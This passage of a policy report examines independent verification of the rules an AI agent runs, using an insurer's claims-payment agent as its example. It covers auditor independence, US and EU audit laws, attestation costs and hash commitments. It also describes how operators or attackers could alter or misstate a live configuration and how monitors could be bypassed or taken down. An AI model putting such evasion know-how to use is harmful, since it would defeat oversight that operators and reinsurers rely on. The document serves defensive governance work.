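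The Veraison case supports Wehrung, because the missing comparison was an ordinary programming mistake that Sokolov found with an ordinary test. Whether Wehrung's warning about attack surface holds depends more on what the second verifier can do. If it can only reject a server, an attacker who takes it over can cause false alarms or stop payments but can't make version 42 pass. If it can overrule the first verifier, or holds a password to the governance layer, it gives the attacker a new way in.

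Some of Wehrung's other claims are too strong. Wehrung says independent verification is mathematically impossible if a policy engine can give different results for the same input. Exact replay would fail in that case, but a checker could still measure how often the engine gives each result. Wehrung also wants evidence that doesn't depend on constant human audits, but signatures and hashes can't reveal a payment that nobody recorded.

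Amberg's point about different settings is harder to address with product standards alone. A Common Criteria evaluation covers a product in a specified configuration, but the insurer may change its payment rules every week. Engineers can use familiar methods to check that the approved rules are running. Deciding whether a 5,000-dollar limit is acceptable, and whether the person who approved it had the authority, also requires people who understand insurance and the company's procedures. They can work alongside software engineers without a new discipline, but their work is still needed even if the policy engine is certified.

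## Who should appoint the independent verifier, and what does the law require?

Somebody has to choose and pay the people who judge whether a 5,000-dollar limit is acceptable. The best field evidence favours auditors whom the audited company neither picks nor pays. As of December 2026, the main AI laws and commitments in the United States and the European Union almost never require this. Most let the company assess itself or hire its own auditor.

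### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its polluting factories to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. Each factory used to hire its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested in a two-year field experiment whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

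The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen by lottery, moved to the new arrangement, and the rest carried on as before. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new arrangement, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' readings at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed better with these re-checks.

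Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, regardless of actual emissions. They reported that 7% of plants broke the standard for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also cut emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in character or skill between the two groups can't explain the result.

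A simple model shows why the parts of the new arrangement support each other. Let $L$ be the future business an auditor loses by reporting a violation, $q$ the chance that a re-check exposes a false pass, and $P$ the penalty for one. Honesty pays when

$$qP > L.$$

In an invented example, a failing report costs the auditor a client worth 200,000 dollars. If nobody re-checks reports, the auditor always gains by lying. If one report in five is re-checked, deterring lies takes a penalty of more than a million dollars, which would ruin a small firm. If somebody else assigns the clients, the auditor's loss from a failing report, $L$, falls almost to zero, and a modest penalty is enough. The experiment can't show how much each part of the package contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all of it.

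### What carries over to AI audits

A firm that sells AI audits has the same conflict of interest, because it also wants its clients to come back. Re-checking should be easier than it was in Gujarat, at least for configuration. Two honest auditors who hash the same preserved policy file must get the same 64 characters, whereas honest engineers can get different readings from a chimney because its output changes between visits. If auditors had to keep the signed evidence behind each report, an inspector could recheck one report in five without visiting anybody.

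Judgement is harder to re-check. The two security companies that reviewed WhatsApp's Private Processing rated some of the same faults differently, and neither was obviously wrong. An auditor paid more for agreeing with the re-checker may start to write what most auditors would write.

Random assignment works less well when there are few companies to audit. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. An auditor who upsets one of them will probably deal with it again, and may hope for consulting work or a job there. Developers would also have to let a randomly assigned auditor see their prompts and perhaps their model weights. Insurers and banks that run AI agents resemble Gujarat's plants much more closely, because there are many of them and their payment rules are fairly similar.

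Gujarat also had a numerical limit on particulates and a regulator that could punish a plant for exceeding it. An auditor can establish that the insurer ran version 42 on 3 March, but no law limits what an AI agent may pay out. So the finding changes the insurer's behaviour only if someone with power over the insurer, such as the reinsurer, cares about it.

### When contractors graded themselves

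The US defence department has tried self-assessment on a large scale. Since the end of 2017 it has required contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, and for years it mostly relied on the contractors' own word that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general examined a group of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls, including basic ones such as strong passwords and a second login step.

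A company's own score can differ widely from an outsider's. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the US Justice Department, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. The case shows that hiring an honest outsider isn't enough if only the company receives the result. This is one company, known because prosecutors pursued it, so the case doesn't show how large the typical gap is.

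The department's remedy is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment. A second phase, which requires outside certification for many contractors, was due to begin a year later. A contractor still chooses and pays its assessor, but it must choose a firm that an accreditation body has authorised, and the firm can't certify a system it helped to prepare. Government staff assess the contractors with the most sensitive work. Certificates last three years, and a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies.

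The inspector general's findings are good evidence against relying on self-assessment, but not evidence that CMMC will work, because CMMC keeps the commercial relationship between assessor and client that Gujarat's experiment removed. A three-year certificate would also fit the insurer's payment rules poorly, because if the insurer changes them weekly, the assessor will have seen only one of about 150 versions.

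### Ways to appoint a verifier

The simplest model is for the developer to choose and pay the verifier. The developer can find someone who understands the system, agree on confidentiality and start quickly. Some reviewers are frank under this arrangement, as Trail of Bits was about Meta's Private Processing. But Trail of Bits has a reputation for finding faults, and a company with something to hide can hire another reviewer. It can also limit what the reviewer examines. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a wider endorsement.

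A private contract can fix part of this without legislation. The reinsurer could choose the auditor and receive the report directly, while the insurer pays a fee fixed in advance and has no right to dismiss the auditor. This arrangement suits a large reinsurer with one important client better than it suits a claimant with a 1,800-dollar claim.

Licensing keeps out the worst auditors because a public body sets conditions for entry and can withdraw the licence from a firm that breaks them. However, licensed firms still compete for the same clients. Gujarat's auditors reported false readings even though the state regulator had approved them. Licensed auditors' work therefore needs to be re-checked, because a licence alone mostly shows that a firm completed the required paperwork.

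A regulator could instead pick the verifier or do the work itself. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues for giving this role to the US government, which has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and weapons expertise that no private company can replicate. OpenAI presumably also prefers one federal regime to several state ones, but the point about expertise is sound for risks such as biological weapons. The point has little relevance to an insurer's payment limit.

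A verifier that is independent of the company may still depend on the government. In November 2026, *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, described concerns about the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the US Commerce Department that works on AI safety. Officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. A government that wants its AI companies to win may not welcome a damaging report about one of them. Relying on a single official verifier would also expose everyone to its mistakes, as happened when four laboratories all used Irregular.

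Under a pooled fund, every company in a market pays a levy, and a separate body uses the money to assign auditors. This model is the closest to Gujarat's. The US Senate voted for a similar amendment in 2010, after credit rating agencies had given high ratings to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the issuers. A board would have assigned an agency to each new security of this type. The final law replaced this plan with a study, and issuers still choose their rating agencies. The episode suggests that companies will resist losing the right to choose their auditors, even after a conspicuous failure.

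An evaluator could also work inside the company. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could help with the gap between check and use, because someone present all year has a better chance of seeing version 42 load at 9:05 than an auditor who visits in June.

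US bank supervisors have long used this model, stationing examiners at the largest banks. In 2009, an internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. Evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers may likewise come to see things as the engineers do. It would help to rotate the evaluators, have someone other than the company employ them, and let them report problems outside the company without its permission. The value of the September commitments depends heavily on these terms.

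For the many companies that use AI agents in ordinary business, funding verifiers through a levy, assigning them at random from a licensed list and having a second firm re-check their work would follow the evidence most closely. For the few developers of the most capable models, random assignment would make little difference, and embedded evaluators chosen by a public body seem more promising. Nobody has tested either arrangement on AI companies.

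### Competence and access

Independence is no use if the auditor can't understand the system or see the evidence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that Britain's AI assurance market has more than 524 firms and was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It says third-party firms make up a fairly small part of that market and face many barriers. The government planned to bring experts together to draft a code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on what information auditors need. These would give a new profession standards for licensing its members.

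The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, the procedures by which organisations run their AI. These requirements cover the competence and impartiality of the bodies' auditors. A certificate can support a claim that the insurer has a procedure for approving changes to its payment limit and follows it, but it doesn't establish which limit the server had loaded at a given time.

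Technical testing can examine the running system more directly. Desai describes a joint offering from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the company AIUC that pairs a standard audit of a firm's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents. This is better than a yearly visit, but a policy that changes weekly could still change about a dozen times between tests.

Proposals for auditing frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, would give auditors much deeper access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor who can only send questions to a model will miss problems visible in the model's internal workings or the developer's records. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed several levels of assurance for these companies, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.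 A regulator could require a low level from most companies and a high one where the possible harm is greatest.

An auditor's access can conflict with the insurer's need for secrecy. An auditor who may read the insurer's fraud thresholds but not copy them has no evidence if the insurer later disputes what they were. A reasonable compromise would be to let the auditor keep a hash of the file, with a random number included in the file so that nobody can guess the thresholds from the hash.

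### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help identify risks and substantial modifications. Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it as its own) to keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months.

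Neither article requires log entries to include the policy version, or the provider to give outsiders a summary that would expose later rewriting. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. If a dispute about a payment on 3 March began in October, the provider might already have lawfully deleted the log, unless other rules, such as those for financial firms, required it to be kept longer. The technical documentation must be kept for ten years and must describe how the system's versions relate and what has changed, but the provider writes it.

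Article 43 of the EU AI Act covers the assessment a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider assesses itself. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, if the provider hasn't fully applied recognised technical standards. AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, which often also involves a notified body.

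National authorities approve the notified bodies, but the provider may choose any of them and pays for the work. In a narrow exception, a public authority assesses biometric systems intended for use by police, immigration and asylum authorities or EU institutions, so the provider cannot choose the assessor.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that it didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Raising a payment limit might not count if the provider had planned for the increase. These rules may well not apply to the insurer's claims agent at all, because the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not handling property claims.

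None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Illinois

In early July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the state's attorney general can enforce.

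Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires an auditor every year and may pay it, but can't make the payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Nothing stops the developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more agreeable one the next year, so the pressure that corrupted Gujarat's audits remains.

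The auditor has a right to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must cover compliance, any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, and the audit's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

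The auditor mainly checks the developer's safety framework, a published document about how it manages catastrophic risks, and whether the developer follows it. After making a material change to the framework, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. This creates a public version history of the framework, but not of live settings. An auditor reviewing internal controls could ask to see the configuration of a running safety filter, but the text doesn't require this, and it has no rule about checking at times the developer can't predict.

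### California

California has regulated auditors but does not require developers to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom approved two bills on 9 September 2026.

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the AI controls that state law requires. An auditor can't evaluate its own work, or assign someone to audit a subject for which that person had material responsibility as an employee of the audited company in the previous 12 months. It must keep its evidence for ten years. People can report misconduct to the state, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the register.

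Registration proves little about competence. An auditor supplies its own description, its procedures and the basis for any claims about their accuracy, and the state publishes these with a statement that it does not endorse any auditor. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, but it treats licensed accountants as meeting both this requirement and the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. Those standards were written with financial controls in mind, and an accountant who is careful about conflicts of interest may still not know how to read an attestation report.

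Every audit report must describe its limitations, including any gaps in the evidence or in the auditor's access to systems, which would be useful for configuration. If the insurer showed its auditor a folder of approved policies but no live server, the auditor would have to report that. Accountants who use the exemption must still address the same subject matter, under their own reporting standards.

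The companion law goes further on expertise but is voluntary for developers. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The company under assessment may pay them at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency can suspend a designation for conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

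Under an earlier version, a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if one of these organisations had certified its model before the injury, unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence and doesn't settle the case. Without the liability shield, a lenient certifier is less valuable to developers, but they also lose their main incentive to hire any certifier.

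### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the act and California's existing frontier law generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Latham & Watkins confirm that neither state has an equivalent of the Illinois audit.

Congress has not enacted such a duty either. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. The same article describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several AI companies for possible unfair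 or deceptive practices. A company that knowingly told customers it was running version 41 while it ran version 42 could face a similar inquiry under existing law if someone discovered the discrepancy.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, stands in place of a law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary promises. Each company will monitor its models through internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

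Under the accord, an outside auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, so the assessment could in principle cover running settings. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will develop standards among themselves.

Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, calls it a critical gap that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside checks on assessors' work. An auditor from another firm, A-LIGN, made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for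 a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and stricter entry rules would probably bring such firms more work. Desai's description of the gap is still accurate, but her remedies are more open to question because they let the developer choose and pay the assessor. The Gujarat results suggest that qualifications and disclosure won't be enough unless someone other than the developer hires the assessor.

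CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the administration and the companies agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditor could therefore be hired a month before the standards it is supposed to check against are in place. The reported milestones don't define independence.

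Until the law requires more, the reinsurer could insist by contract on choosing the auditor. The auditor would collect signed policy hashes from the live servers at random times and compare the year's log with the bank's ledger. None of the measures below requires that much.

| Measure | Binding? | Who verifies | Who picks the verifier | Does it reach running settings and version history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
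| EU AI Act, articles 12, 19 and 43 | Yes, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | The provider for most listed uses; a notified body for some biometric systems and many products | The provider, from an approved list, with a narrow exception for public authorities | Partly: the running system must keep logs, and the provider documents its versions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large frontier developers; audits start in 2028 | An outside auditor, every year | The developer | Mainly documents, procedures and internal controls; the auditor may ask for more |
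| California AB 1405 | Yes, for auditors, from 2029; it orders no audits | A registered auditor, where another law or a client calls for an audit | Usually the company under audit | It can cover systems as well as procedures, but requires no live measurement |
| California SB 813 | No duty on developers | A state-designated organisation | The company, if it wants an assessment | Possibly: the criteria concern systems in operation, but don't mention version history |
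| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | The developer; no outside audit | Nobody | Documents and disclosures |
| Great American AI Act | No, a draft from June 2026 | No duty in force | No duty in force | No duty in force |
| White House accord | No | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | The company | Working controls in principle; no agreed method and no rule on version history |

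## What does independent attestation cost, and when is it worth having?

Independent attestation costs money, slows changes, puts secrets at risk and makes the operator depend on outsiders. It is worth having when it would catch expensive faults that a cheaper internal check would miss. There is little evidence on what it costs for AI governance layers, so the best guide is a similar duty that US listed companies have had for two decades.

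### Sarbanes-Oxley audits

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess the internal controls that keep their company's financial reports accurate. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment, but it exempts many small and newly listed companies. Researchers can therefore compare companies that have an outside attestation with companies that have only their managers' assessment.

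The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal policy for Congress, studied 98 companies that had recently lost the exemption. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reports that the median company's audit fees rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. The median rise was $80,000 in the year before, when some companies were already preparing, and $47,000 in the year after. Auditors don't bill separately for the attestation, so these figures only approximate its cost, and GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent all companies.

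Attestation adds internal costs as well as audit fees. One biotechnology company exempt from Sarbanes-Oxley section 404(b) told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Arcutis, which makes skin treatments, has spent $11 million on section 404(b) so far, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*.

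Small companies pay less in total than large ones, but more in proportion to their assets. Much of the work is the same whatever the company's size. In a 2023 survey that GAO cites, companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year on internal compliance work, while those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million.

The costs of attesting a governance configuration probably follow a similar pattern. The insurer has to decide what the configuration includes, write it in a standard form and keep the reference values current. After that, each additional check costs very little. Jin and colleagues' system, for example, signed a proof in about a tenth of a second. A firm with one AI agent might therefore pay nearly as much to get started as a bank with a hundred agents, unless a software supplier does the work once for all its customers.

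### Did the audits help?

Studies of the benefits disagree. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They also estimated that companies that misreported their controls lost $719 million in operating performance, almost twice the savings, because they didn't fix the problems. Share prices were slow to reflect the hidden weaknesses, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value. Shareholders who sold before the fall gained at the expense of those who bought, so the $935 million isn't a straightforward loss.

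Shareholders of every exempt company benefited from the savings, while the losses fell on shareholders of a small group of companies. Attestation of AI settings would probably have the same political problem, since most operators would pay every year for checks that found no problems.

Jenny McCallen and three colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion, summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They compared companies just above and just below the legal threshold of $75 million in publicly held shares, which should be very similar except that those above it need the attestation. They estimated that attested companies paid 50% more in audit fees and had 25% higher overheads. They found no evidence that these companies' financial statements were more reliable or that their reports of weak controls were better warnings.

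This design isolates the effect of the rule well, but only for companies near the threshold. Serious accounting errors are also rare, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. GAO cites official figures for 2014 to 2016 showing that about 2.5% of exempt companies and 2.7% of comparable attested ones had to make material corrections to their accounts each year. These figures exclude a category of mostly young exempt companies, whose rate was 4%. There is good evidence that outside attestation is expensive for small companies, but mixed evidence on whether it improves their accounts.

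*Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees listed companies, would exempt many more companies from needing an auditor's attestation. About 81% of reporting companies, with 6.5% of the market's publicly held shares by value, would qualify for the exemption, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan, calculates that about 1,600 companies would no longer need the attestation. They would include GE Vernova, whose publicly held shares are worth $144 billion, because it has been separately listed for less than five years. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expects final rules on the SEC's current proposals in early 2027.

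Cunningham (2025) told Congress that the intensity of an audit should depend on risk, not company size. That advice suits AI agents particularly well. For example, a three-person company whose agent can move $50 million needs closer checking than a supermarket chain whose agent suggests recipes.

### A break-even calculation

Let $p$ be the yearly chance that a wrong setting goes live, $\ell$ the loss for each day it stays live, and $D_0$ and $D_1$ the number of days before someone notices without and with the attestation. An attestation that costs $C$ a year pays for itself if

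$$C < p \,\ell\, (D_0 - D_1).$$

Suppose the wrong payment limit would cost the insurer 20,000 dollars a day, the chance of its going live is 5% a year, and nobody would notice for 90 days. An attestation that reduces this to one day saves an average of

$$0.05 \times 20{,}000 \times 89 = 89{,}000$$

dollars a year. On these invented numbers, a service costing 30,000 dollars would be a bargain, but an audit costing as much as GAO's median fee increase would not.

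The insurer should compare the attestation with the next cheapest method, not with doing nothing. If an automatic internal check would find an honest mistake within two days, the outside attestation saves only one day, or an average of 1,000 dollars a year. Most of its remaining value lies in catching deliberate misstatement and tampering, which the internal check could miss. An honest insurer gains little from that directly, but the reinsurer gains much more, so the reinsurer may have to offer cheaper cover to get the insurer to agree.

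### Approval before or after an urgent change

At two o'clock on a Saturday morning, the insurer discovers that a fraud ring is submitting 60 claims an hour for 490 dollars each, a total of 29,400 dollars an hour, and version 41 allows the agent to pay them all. If the reinsurer must approve every policy change and its office doesn't open until nine on Monday, the ring can collect about 1.6 million dollars in the 55 hours before anyone is allowed to change the limit.

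There is still a good argument for prior approval, because later review can't undo some harm. In May 2025, Grok's prompt was changed without review, and a log entry would not have undone the answers that followed. Nor can a later review recover money from a fraudster who has disappeared. And if staff can skip approval by calling a change urgent, they may start to do so routinely.

The insurer can avoid most of this conflict by treating cuts and increases differently. Cutting the limit to zero sends every claim to a handler, so the agent can't make a payment that version 41 would have refused. The two companies could prepare for this in advance:

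1. The reinsurer approves an emergency version that is identical to version 41 except for a limit of zero, and keeps its hash as a second reference value.
2. The engineer on duty may load that version at any time. The layer records her name, the time and her reason in the log before the change takes effect.
3. The next attestation shows the emergency hash, which the verifier accepts.
4. On Monday, someone who took no part in the change reviews it.
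5. Returning to version 41 requires a second person's agreement, since the fraud ring would welcome an early return.

A stricter setting isn't always safer. If the limit is zero and no handlers work at weekends, a family whose house floods at the weekend can't get money for a hotel. Prompts are even harder to compare than limits, because a program can check that zero is less than 500 but not that one prompt is stricter than another.

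Sometimes the urgent change is an increase, for example when a storm brings thousands of honest claims and the insurer wants to raise the limit to 2,000 dollars for a day. It could do this without prior approval if the layer also capped the total extra payments at, say, 200,000 dollars, which would then be the most the insurer could lose before the review. Making a change first and reviewing it later works when somebody can reverse the harm or cap it in advance. A change that might release instructions for a biological weapon meets neither condition and should wait for approval.

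### Secrecy and guessable hashes

A fraudster who knows that claims up to 500 dollars get no human check will ask for 490. A competitor could also copy the insurer's fraud rules, which may have taken years to develop. These are good reasons not to publish the whole configuration. But secrecy provides less protection than it seems to, because a patient fraudster can find the limit by submitting claims of different sizes and seeing which ones a person handles. Secrecy can also protect an operator from embarrassment, for example if a chatbot's prompt contained an instruction to ignore criticism of the owner.

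The insurer could publish only a hash of its settings, which would stop it from later claiming that they were different. But a hash hides a setting only if nobody can guess it. If a competitor knows the file's layout and knows that the limit is a whole number of dollars up to 10,000, it can hash the file with each possible value and look for a match. An ordinary laptop can compute a million short hashes in a second, so the search takes about a hundredth of a second.

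As with the entries in its policy log, the insurer can prevent this by adding a long random value $r$ before it hashes the setting $x$:

$$C = H(r \,\|\, x).$$

If $r$ has 256 bits, the competitor would have to guess both $r$ and $x$, which is infeasible. The insurer keeps $r$ secret and reveals it with $x$ if there is a dispute. Cryptographers call $C$ a commitment.

The insurer needs a new random value for each version. Otherwise, once it reveals $r$ in one dispute, anyone can guess the limits in all the other versions. The random value must also have a fixed length. If the length could vary, the insurer could hash a string ending in 97500 and later claim either a random value ending in 97 and a limit of 500, or a random value ending in 9 and a limit of 7,500, because both give the same hash.

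Selective disclosure lets the insurer reveal one setting and hide the rest. The insurer commits to each setting separately and combines the commitments in a Merkle tree, the structure that transparency logs use. With eight settings, it can show the reinsurer the payment limit, its random value and three hashes, which the reinsurer can use to confirm that the limit is included under the tree's published root. But the hidden settings might include an exception that removes the limit for certain customers. The reinsurer therefore needs to see every setting that can affect the limit, or at least a list of what the hidden ones control.

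With a zero-knowledge proof, the insurer could show that it knows an $r$ and an $x$ for which

$$C = H(r \,\|\, x) \quad \text{and} \quad x \le 500.$$

The reinsurer learns that the committed limit is at most 500 dollars, but not its exact value, whether the server has loaded it, or whether a hidden exception applies. Such proofs are practical for short written rules, but for a large guardrail classifier, producing the proof generally takes far more computing than running the classifier.

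The insurer could also let an inspector read everything under a confidentiality agreement. Of these methods, only this one lets somebody judge whether the rules are sensible, as NCC Group's consultants did with WhatsApp's private prompts. Everyone else then has to trust the inspector's honesty and skill. The inspector should hash the files she reads and compare the result with the measurement from the live server, in case the insurer showed her different ones.

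### What happens when the verifier is down

If the bank pays only when a verifier has approved the server, a fault at the verifier stops payments even though nothing is wrong at the insurer. A verifier that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If payments also need a log and a certificate service, each also available 99.9% of the time, and the three fail independently, total downtime is about 26 hours a year. An attacker who can't break into the insurer could still halt its payments by flooding the verifier with requests. A routine security patch could also halt payments if it changes every server's measurement before the reinsurer has the new reference value.

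A grace period is better than letting payments continue whenever the verifier fails to answer, which would let anyone run version 42 by blocking the verifier. If each approval lasts four hours and the server renews it well before it expires, a shorter outage need not stop anything. However, a wrong version could also run for up to four hours. When the grace period ends, the agent's limit can fall to zero while the rest of the system keeps running, so handlers can still pay claims.

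If the verifier reports the wrong hash, rather than nothing at all, the limit should fall to zero at once, because waiting would help only whoever made the change.

### Concentration of control

Critics raised a broader objection in the early 2000s, when hardware companies promoted "trusted computing", the technology behind today's TPMs. This hardware can protect a machine against its owner. A record company could use remote attestation to send songs only to music players that enforced its restrictions, and a software maker could make its customers' files unreadable in a rival's program. Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, called it "treacherous computing". Ross Anderson, a Cambridge cryptographer, warned that whoever controlled the infrastructure would gain enormous power, as if everyone had to use the same bank, accountant or lawyer.

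Some critics proposed an "owner override", which would let a computer's owner produce an attestation of her choice. The industry group behind the technology refused, and supporters argued that with an override, nobody could trust another person's machine. Their argument holds for the reinsurer, because it wants evidence that the insurer can't alter.

The objection is weaker when a company agrees by contract to attestation for one payment system than when consumers must accept it to use their own computers. But the concern about power remains, because few companies make the processors that can sign these measurements and few cloud providers rent them out. If one of them withdrew its certificates, or a government ordered it to, every insurer that relied on them could lose its cover on the same day. A large cloud provider could also make attestation difficult for customers who don't buy its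 own governance software.

The reinsurer can limit this dependence by accepting evidence from at least two chip makers and keeping its own copies of the reference values. It should also restrict the requirement to the servers that can move money, so the insurer can run whatever it likes on the others. These measures cost more than using a single supplier, and a small insurer may not be able to afford them.

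A shortage of qualified auditors could also concentrate control. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimates that Britain's AI assurance industry could grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. That growth would give customers more choice only if new firms share in it.

### When a certificate replaces scrutiny

A certificate can do harm if people stop looking for problems once they have it. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had given 34% of them an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the errors or the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public.

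That doesn't mean that two-thirds of favourable opinions are wrong, because the study looked only at companies whose accounts were wrong. Suppose that 3% of companies have faulty accounts, and that auditors give a favourable opinion to 66% of those and to 95% of the sound ones. The chance that a company with a favourable opinion has faulty accounts is

$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.66}{0.03 \times 0.66 + 0.97 \times 0.95} \approx 0.021.$$

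On these assumptions, the favourable opinion lowers the estimated risk from 3% to about 2.1%, while an adverse opinion would raise it to about 17%. An investor therefore learns much more from a bad report than from a good one. The 3% and 95% are invented, but the same is likely to hold for any check that misses most faults.

The share of bad reports can fall because companies leave the group being counted. Among one class of US companies, the share with ineffective controls fell from 12.8% to 9.1% in 2020. Audit Analytics' *Major Improvements Seen in ICFR Due to Filer Status Change* attributes part of the improvement to a rule change that moved companies out of that class. A regulator that counted only attested AI systems could mistake a similar fall for better controls if operators with poor controls stopped seeking attestation.

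Some defenders of attestation also say it makes people more careful. An SEC commissioner who opposed a 2020 exemption argued in the SEC's *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements* that attestation focuses the people responsible and makes them more accountable. Several audit committee members told GAO that it brings rigour and discipline. Clayton (2020), then the SEC's chairman, supported the exemption and said that global investors had mostly not raised missing attestations as a concern. Both sides relied largely on what people in the industry believed. McCallen and colleagues did not find better accounts with attestation, which is a reason to be cautious about the claim that it makes people more careful.

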